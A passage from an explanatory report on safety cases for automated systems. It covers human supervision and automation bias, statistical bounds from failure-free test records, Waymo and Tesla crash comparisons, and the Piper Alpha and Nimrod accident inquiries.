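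RDW's case depends on the driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*, RDW does not regard the system as self-driving. The driver remains legally responsible and must be able to step in at any moment. The car monitors the driver's attention, gives warnings and can temporarily lock the driver out of the system.

Driver supervision can work even if drivers are mediocre supervisors, provided that the software rarely makes dangerous errors. Suppose an ordinary driver makes one dangerous error every 100,000 kilometres and the software makes one every 20,000. The supervised car is safer than the ordinary driver if the person supervising it catches more than 80% of the software's errors. If the software makes one every 50,000 kilometres, catching just over half is enough. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how many errors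 ordinary owners catch after months of use, or of how often they crash with the system on. Making drivers legally liable for crashes doesn't ensure that they will brake in time to prevent them.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argues that drivers find it harder to stay attentive as assistance becomes more capable. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) accepts that driver monitoring can reduce this effect but not that it can eliminate it. ETSC also asked RDW for the evidence behind the approval and for details of how the monitoring works. Outsiders have found these hard to check because Tesla asked for its safety file to remain confidential, as Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

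NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US road safety regulator whether it had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. The videos suggest that the driver monitoring has holes, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many drivers use the systems.

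Sweden's transport authority objected that the car could exceed speed limits. In November RDW approved a change that cuts the maximum excess from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). This moves a task from the driver to an engineered limit, which is much easier to test.

In October, Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval of Tesla's FSD. Prior (2026) reports in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that by late November 12 of the 27 EU member states supported the system, three short of the number needed. The states may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) on the system, now called "Tesla Assisted Driving".

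### What makes people better checkers

Driver monitoring can keep drivers awake and facing the road, but the test-track crashes show that a driver can watch the road and still not be ready to intervene.

A common recommendation in medicine is for doctors to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. It may not be enough, since Chanda's physicians all answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 clinicians to see a GPT-4 system's diagnosis either before or after making their own. The groups scored 85% and 82%, with no significant difference overall, though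 clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The trial included no planted errors, so it is weak evidence about how well clinicians resist bad advice.

Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians' answers influenced the system's. When clinicians gave the system their diagnoses first, its list included all of them in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when it went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to record both before showing either one to the clinician or the system. It can then send disagreements to a third reader, as many breast screening programmes do. With Chanda's physicians, this would have exposed at least 48 of CORA's 92 errors, but the third reader would have had to settle at least 30% of all answers.

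Training has had mixed results. The KAUST page describes a trial in which an AI literacy course raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points, but the physicians misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's output had also taken a course. Explaining the AI's reasoning does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

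Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. About half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may work less well on real mistakes, since other models are likely to make some of the same ones.

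### Giving the person credit in a safety case

A safety case should give the human layer little or no credit without measurements of how the person performs after the machine has failed. The shuttle's supervisor was assumed to miss one pedestrian in a hundred. If the supervisor misses half of the pedestrians that the software misses, and the collision monitor still fails independently one time in a hundred, all three layers fail together one time in 20,000 rather than one in a million. Without the supervisor, the figure would be one in 10,000.

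Better evidence comes from staging machine failures without warning, among people who have used the system long enough to trust it. If they caught all of 29 staged failures, that would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that they miss no more than one in ten. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar audit for hospitals, which would compare the errors of clinicians and AI on the same cases. Testers should keep failures as rare as is practical, because people who expect a failure every few minutes will watch more closely than they would at work. Airports already do something like this by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images during normal shifts, which measures the screeners' performance and gives them more to find.

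The design of the task matters as much as the choice of person. A safety case can rely more on a supervisor to decide whether a stopped shuttle may pass a parked van than to spot a child that a moving shuttle has failed to detect. In the first task, the shuttle is already in a safe state, and the supervisor knows that a decision is needed and has time to look.

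## Test mileage and operating records

The calculation that gave an upper bound of one miss in ten from 29 successful drills applies to any record without failures, whether of drills, miles or patients.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the true failure probability were higher, a failure-free record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

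Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system completes *n* trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. For a campus shuttle that completes 3,000 trips without a collision, the bound is about one collision per 1,000 trips. Lowering that bound tenfold would take 30,000 trips without a collision. One failure in the record raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

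The rule assumes that the system stays the same, that somebody notices every failure, and that the trials resemble future use. For example, three thousand trips during the summer holidays are poor evidence of how the system will perform in the first week of term.

### A prescribing pilot in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah shows how a developer can use small samples to release a system in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

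If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 cases without an error, the bound is about 0.6%. The harm an error does determines whether 3% is low enough for physicians to stop approving prescriptions in advance. At a 3% error rate, the next 400 patients would receive about 12 wrong prescriptions. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so few of these errors should do lasting damage. A 3% bound would be far too high for blood thinners.

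The physicians also have to notice the errors. If they catch only half, 100 clean approvals support a bound of about 6%. Both stages are likely to miss rare harms. For example, a mistake that affects one patient in 5,000 has a 90% chance of never occurring in the first 500 cases. The weekly samples will slowly add evidence, at least until the company changes the model.

### Miles without a death

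*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

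That figure assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate near the human level to within 20%, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only about 4 million miles without a reported injury.

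Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo added about 50 million of those miles in three months.

Passing that figure does not by itself prove the claim, because the calculation assumes that nobody died in any crash involving the cars, whoever caused it. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark also covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo has done most of its driving on city streets.

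A shorter record without deaths is even weaker evidence. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers on comparable roads would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so they would have a one in three chance of having none.

In an exchange on a system safety mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before mass operation. Jones's 100,000 cars would already be carrying the public. Regulators have the same difficulty with airliners. The accident record shows that most types have been safe,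 but not whether a new type will be an exception.

### The limit on proving very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini had made a more general version of this argument in 1993. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion flying hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Three thousand hours of test flights support a bound of only one in 1,000 hours, a million times too weak. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that test flights before certification added almost nothing to people's existing confidence, and that the other evidence didn't justify such strong claims either.

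A clean record predicts little by itself. Suppose an assessor starts with no information about a shuttle and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After *n* clean trips, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half, so after a clean year this assessor would expect only about an even chance of another.

Assessors of a real vehicle always have more information than this. Its developers have analysed hazards, run simulations and built in safety monitors, and the assessment should give all of this some weight.

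### Using confidence from the safety case

Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine earlier evidence with test results. The assessor begins with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it as the results arrive. But few assessors could justify a complete prior, and when testing produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the prior chosen for mathematical convenience.

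In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system has met its engineering goal, and then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) derived this result for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Suppose the university wants 95% confidence that the shuttle makes no more than one dangerous error every 10,000 km. The developer was aiming for one per million. If the shuttle missed that goal, the least favourable possibility is that its true rate is just over the university's limit, because such a shuttle is dangerous enough to matter but hard to tell from a good one. The calculation is easiest with odds:

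odds after testing = odds before testing × (chance of a clean record if the goal was met ÷ chance if it was missed)

A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the university needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. A clean record over 7,500 km does this, because a shuttle that met its goal has a 99% chance of one and a shuttle at the limit has a 47% chance, a ratio of about 2.1.

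| Confidence before testing that the shuttle met its goal | Clean kilometres needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | None |

The rule of three would require 30,000 km. Strong evidence from the safety case can therefore reduce the testing by three-quarters, while weak evidence increases it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for Kalra and Paddock's problem. Showing that a car is at least as safe as human drivers takes 69 million miles without a death if there is 90% confidence that it is 100 times safer than they are, and 476 million miles if that confidence is 10%.

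An over-optimistic prior can create false confidence. Suppose the developer claims 90% confidence, but only half of the projects with similar evidence have met such a goal. After 7,500 clean kilometres, the university believes it has reached 95% confidence, when the evidence supports only 68%. The test is unlikely to expose the mistake, because a shuttle at the limit passes it almost half the time. If the developer had claimed 95% beforehand, the university would have required no test at all.

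The prior therefore needs its own argument. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved free of safety faults. Simple safety monitors are a promising source of this evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues include the method in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, where reviewers can challenge the prior like any other claim. Among other things, reviewers should check that the prior doesn't already rely on the test drives used in the calculation.

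After one death, the method requires a developer with 90% prior confidence to log 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely. It requires more because, in the worst case, a car that met its goal would be nearly perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal, however many miles the car drives without incident. Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior for one question, such as the confidence in a limit, is not the least favourable for another, such as the expected number of crashes. An assessor who reuses it can end up too optimistic while believing the calculation is cautious.

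### When the software or the city changes

These calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, which is rarely true for long. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that receives new software after driving 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim of human-level safety. The number of additional miles it needs depends on how sure the developer is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

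| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old version had strong evidence of its own from design and verification, while this calculation supports the new version only by comparing it with the old one. A developer who repeats the verification for the new version can count that evidence directly and may need much less driving.

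The same problem arises when an unchanged car moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting count as much as about 120 from the new one. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence is 84% without the old evidence and 90% with it. Old records have some value, but treating each old mile as equal to a new one greatly overstates it.

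### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's total mileage also spans several cities and several years of software changes, but it is still by far the largest published record of driverless operation. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on a public website, where outside researchers can download the crash data. The latest peer-reviewed paper behind the site, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles.

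Teoh and colleagues made a separate comparison at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They used federal crash reports, state police records and Waymo's published mileage, and submitted the results to a journal in 2026.

| Comparison | Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
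| Waymo, 220.6 million miles to March 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% (82–99%) |
| | Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% (79–85%) |
| | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% (77–86%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| | Any nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The uncertainty intervals for Waymo's own comparison are calculated from its published crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. The estimate for serious crashes is based on 3 crashes, compared with about 50 expected from the benchmark. By June 2026, Waymo estimated the reductions at 95% for serious injuries and 82% for all injuries.

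The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area and, instead of raising the human figure, exclude Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. The two methods also count different Waymo crashes over different periods. Their estimates of the overall reduction in injury crashes are still close, so Waymo's result probably doesn't depend on its choice of benchmark.

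The comparison for less serious crashes depends much more on judgement about which crashes to count than comparisons based on airbag deployments or serious injuries do. Companies had to report nearly every contact, including scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore. The three IIHS researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. If they had kept all of them, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human figure.

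Other differences bias the comparison in favor of driverless cars. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes from every company that files federal reports. Among those above a fixed severity threshold, 28% injured somebody, compared with 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. For driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Sending cars out empty protects the people who would have been in them, but it isn't evidence of better driving, and it adds traffic if the cars make extra trips.

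Human drivers also have older cars on average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance comparison that addressed this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Newer car technology therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

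Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't make a car "safe", since the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Their comparison also couldn't adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Both comparisons also exclude freeways.

Waymo's cars are much better at avoiding some types of crash than others. Teoh and colleagues found that they ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into them only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this estimate is based on only three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's longer record includes 9 injury crashes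 with cyclists, compared with the 56 expected from its benchmark.

None of these results applies to other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. Jang compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage, and finds that crashes involving a single vehicle or a turn across oncoming traffic make up a smaller share for driverless cars. This comparison covers every operator, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

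There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than average human drivers on city streets. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. A safety case for a new city or a new kind of road still needs an argument that the record applies there.

### Hazards that averages hide

A good average crash rate can include very bad performance in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and a robotaxi's crash rate there is 50 times its average elsewhere. Its overall rate rises by only about 0.5%, far too little to notice. Most cars that illegally pass a school bus don't hit anyone, so they add nothing to the crash count.

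Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The company also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The crash comparisons exclude freeways, so they could not have revealed a problem there.

Crash databases also miss harm that happens without a collision, such as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and may contribute to a patient's death. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, told companies to stop their cars interfering with first responders and planned to meet them about it. The Transportation Department considers a driverless car that can't deal safely with first responders a danger to the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop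 Interfering With First Responders*. NHTSA also plans to define driving skills that automated vehicles must have, with tests for each, and aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

These failures are also common-cause failures. Some human drivers pass stopped school buses, but most don't, and one driver's mistake doesn't affect how the others drive. If every car in a fleet runs the same software, they may all make the same mistake on the same afternoon.

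### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Tesla's figures raise the more basic question of whether the two sides of a comparison measure the same thing. Chief executive Elon Musk and other Tesla leaders have cited statistics that they say show its supervised "Full Self-Driving" system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation that disputed this. Researchers told Reuters that Tesla had counted only crashes that triggered airbags in its own cars, but compared them with a national rate that includes much less severe crashes. The national average also comes from much older cars.

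The first mismatch can have a large effect. In the cities where Waymo operates, its benchmark for human drivers is 1.68 airbag crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' rate for all police-reported crashes is 4.06. Both figures describe average human drivers, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that one group is more than twice as safe as the other.

Even a fair comparison would measure the system and its supervising driver together, so it could support a claim about supervised driving but would be poor evidence that the car could drive safely without supervision.

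In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data, and set a 7 July deadline for an answer. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters. Tesla had also given the disputed figures to European regulators considering whether to approve the system.

### Checking the safety case in service

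Crash statistics reveal a problem only after people have crashed. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement, with a threshold, that tests whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds in service. Regulators increasingly require some form of in-service monitoring, but an SPI is more specific than a general duty to report accidents. For the shuttle, the indicators might include these:

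| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The driving software misses no more than one pedestrian in a hundred | Pedestrians that the radar detected and the software missed | 1 in 100 |
| The supervisor stops the shuttle in time | Failures in unannounced drills | 1 in 10 |
| The layers rarely fail from a shared cause | Pedestrians missed by both cameras and radar, found by reviewing footage from cameras beside the route | 1 in 10,000 |
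| The shuttle stays within its ODD | Trips on which it met ice | None |

If the software misses five of the next hundred pedestrians, the result is a defeater for the claim even if nobody is hurt, because software that met the claim would miss that many less than 1% of the time. The developer then has to fix the software, restrict the shuttle or revise the argument.

Indicators like these reveal problems much sooner than crash counts do, which is useful after a software update. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month and, at its usual rate, would have about 12 injury crashes over that distance. If an update doubled the rate, the increase would probably become visible within a month or two, after a dozen or more extra crashes. A count of school buses that the cars failed to stop for could reveal a bad update within days, but only if someone had thought to track it.

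An indicator can still miss the failures that matter most. If the data come from the shuttle's own sensors, a pedestrian they all miss is never counted. The third indicator in the table therefore needs separate cameras. It also takes the longest to measure, because checking a rate of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Developers may also be tempted to choose measurements that are easy to collect. Companies have long counted disengagements, when a test driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

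Outsiders have fewer measurements. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls the federal system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and several reports may describe the same crash. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. A regulator could then at least check whether a company's claimed crash rate still holds after its cars change or move to a new city.

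## Piper Alpha, Nimrod and the inquiries into safety cases

An accident inquiry traces a failure back through the people, equipment and documents that should have prevented it. Two British inquiries did much to shape safety cases. The first, into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, led to a law requiring a safety case for every offshore installation. The second investigated a fire that destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006. The aircraft's safety case had listed the hazard that caused the fire, but nobody had dealt with that hazard.

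### Before Piper Alpha

Safety cases were already in use by 1988. British nuclear sites operate under licences that require the operator to produce them, and since 1979 the nuclear regulator has published the principles it uses to assess them. In 1984 new regulations on major accident hazards, known as CIMAH, brought a similar duty to chemical plants. Companies holding large quantities of dangerous substances had to submit a written report on what could go wrong and how they controlled it. Offshore platforms had no such duty and instead followed detailed rules, which the Department of Energy enforced by inspection.

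### Piper Alpha, layer by layer

On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night crew on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental, tried to restart a pump that handled condensate, a flammable liquid. The day shift had removed the pump's relief valve for maintenance and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. According to Engineers Ireland's *Piper Alpha*, nobody had fully tightened the plate. Condensate escaped and exploded, and within hours fire had destroyed most of the platform. The disaster killed 167 men. This account is a reconstruction, because investigators had little physical evidence and no senior manager from the platform survived (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018).

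A permit-to-work system should stop people from using equipment that others are repairing. Each job needs a signed form, and the equipment stays out of use until somebody signs off the work. FABIG's *Piper Alpha*, from an industry group on fires and explosions, describes how slack the platform's system had become. Forms often lacked signatures or gas test results, and supervisors often left them on the control room desk instead of returning them in person. The lead safety operator monitored the system and reported no problems, which managers took as evidence that it worked, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*. They had reason to doubt it, because a contract rigger had died in September 1987 in an accident that exposed faults in both the permits and the shift handovers, as Lloyd's Market Association's *Piper Alpha* (2020) recounts. Occidental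 pleaded guilty over the death but made no substantive improvement to the permit system.

*Remembering Piper Alpha* (CCPS, 2013) reports that at the shift change the outgoing crew mentioned the work on the pump but not the missing valve, which was also left out of the control room and maintenance logs. The night crew could have learned about the valve from the permit, the handover or the logs, but all three defences depended on the day shift passing on the same fact.

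The platform's fire pumps could start automatically and spray seawater on a fire. That night they were on manual control to protect divers working near the water intakes, a stricter precaution than company policy required. After the explosion, men tried several times to reach the pumps and failed. The pumps might not have helped much anyway. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* reports that Occidental's own tests three years earlier had found 40–50% of the spray nozzles blocked. This layer therefore had two serious holes, and a precaution against a different hazard had created the first.

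The firewalls could have held back a fire, but they were not designed to withstand an explosion, and the first blast knocked them down. An analyst would have been right to count them as a layer against fire only if fires started without an explosion, which is a poor assumption on a gas platform. Burning oil spread to the deck below. After 20 minutes it broke open a gas pipeline from the neighbouring Tartan platform, producing a huge jet of flame, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*.

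Nobody gave an order to evacuate. Smoke cut off the lifeboats, and most of the men were trapped in the accommodation block, where rescuers later found 81 bodies. About 62 men escaped, mainly by climbing down knotted ropes or jumping into the sea.

### What Lord Cullen recommended

The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the government published his report, with 106 recommendations, in November 1990. According to the energy secretary's summary in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, Cullen concluded that Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, but had given too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Frank Dobson, replying for the opposition, said the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations.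 More inspectors might have found more blocked nozzles, but they would still have corrected faults one at a time.

Cullen's main recommendation was that each operator should write a safety case and submit it to the regulator. The case would have to show that the operator's safety management system was adequate, that the operator controlled the major hazards, and that people had a temporary refuge and a way to escape. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The operator would then audit its own safety management regularly, and the regulator would check the audits. Cullen also wanted a single offshore safety regulator within HSE.

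According to Mansfield (1992), the new safety case broadly followed the 1984 rules for chemical plants but added specific analyses. Operators had to examine fire risk, the vulnerability of emergency systems, how smoke and gas might enter the accommodation, and how people would get off the installation. They also had to calculate the chance that people could shelter from an accident and then reach safety. Each analysis addresses something that went wrong on Piper Alpha.

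Cullen preferred an operator's own argument to detailed rules partly because installations differ. In *The public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster*, he called for regulations that would let operators fit safety systems to the site. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) uses the blocked nozzles to illustrate the problem with detailed rules. The rules required spray over a wide area, much of which could not sustain a fire. Covering it all meant using small nozzles, which corrosion from seawater kept blocking. The company cleared the blockages that inspectors found, but by the next inspection other nozzles had blocked. If the company had been free to protect only the areas that could burn, it could have fitted much larger nozzles and concentrated the water there.

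This argument assumes that an operator will act on what it knows. Occidental knew about the problems with its nozzles and permits and did not fix them, and a company like that could write a poor safety case as easily as it followed a poor rule. Under Cullen's scheme, the regulator therefore had to accept the case, and some detailed rules stayed in force. Wilkinson, a safety consultant replying to Nancy Leveson's criticism of safety cases, stresses that Cullen recommended both safety cases and detailed rules.

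### Offshore safety afterwards

The new regulations took effect in May 1993, and after November 1995 nobody could legally operate an installation without an accepted safety case. The best early evidence on their effect is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). For 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers, HSE compared the estimated risk before and after the operators' planned improvements. Expected deaths across the 13 fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall.

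These figures are forecasts from the operators' own risk models, and they assume that the operators would complete the planned work. HSE also acknowledged that the safety case regulations were probably not the only cause. A 1989 law had already required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, and companies had made their own changes after the disaster. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Some companies had also acted early because they knew the regulations were coming, so even a careful comparison of accidents before and after 1993 would misjudge the effect.

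Workers mostly welcomed the change. In a survey of 1,102 people travelling to offshore installations, 72% said that having an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But more than one in five believed that HSE wrote the safety cases, so some of this confidence was based on a misunderstanding. Managers complained about paperwork, and many companies hired outside contractors for the risk calculations.

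Disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are too rare to show whether the new rules improved safety. No accident as deadly happened on a British installation in the following 30 years. But if the old rules would have allowed one such disaster every 30 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of a 30-year period without one even if safety had not improved. Total deaths are not much more informative because, as *Offshore Safety Management Systems* points out, a few major disasters dominate the North Sea figures.

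The regulations were also expensive. Researchers estimated that companies had spent or committed £1.2–1.4 billion on them by the end of 1995. HSE's economists expected them to cost about £1.6–2.4 billion over 15 years. The economists valued the lower risk of catastrophe at £1.1 billion and the reduction in ordinary accidents at £1.5–3.5 billion. On these figures, preventing another Piper Alpha would not have paid for the regulations, so the economic justification depended on better management also preventing smaller accidents. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins calls the cost-benefit test one of the hurdles for proponents of safety case regulation, who must pass it or explain why it doesn't apply.

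### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, which had entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the first fire warning. All 14 people on board died.

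Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent review that appeared as the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design decisions made over about 20 years. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to restart another in flight. It connected the duct to a cooling unit in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. The duct could reach 400 degrees and ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a bay where leaking fuel could collect.

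Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct, though it could have leaked from a pipe coupling. Enemy forces nearby had cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The doubt about the fuel's source matters little for judging the safety case, because the danger in either case was that fuel could reach a very hot duct.

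### How the safety case passed every check

In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001 and lasted nearly four years, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

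BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the duct, Hazard H73, had both labels. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave its customer the impression at meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team and QinetiQ signed off the work. The project team then had to assess the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". The team's leader later told the inquest that the team had considered an explosion in the bay "improbable", Army Technology reported.

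| Who could have caught the fault | Why they did not |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems, which analysed the hazards | It rushed the work and never properly assessed H73 |
| The ministry's project team, which was the customer | It gave the task to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully |
| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | It sent a poorly briefed representative to a critical meeting and signed off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports |
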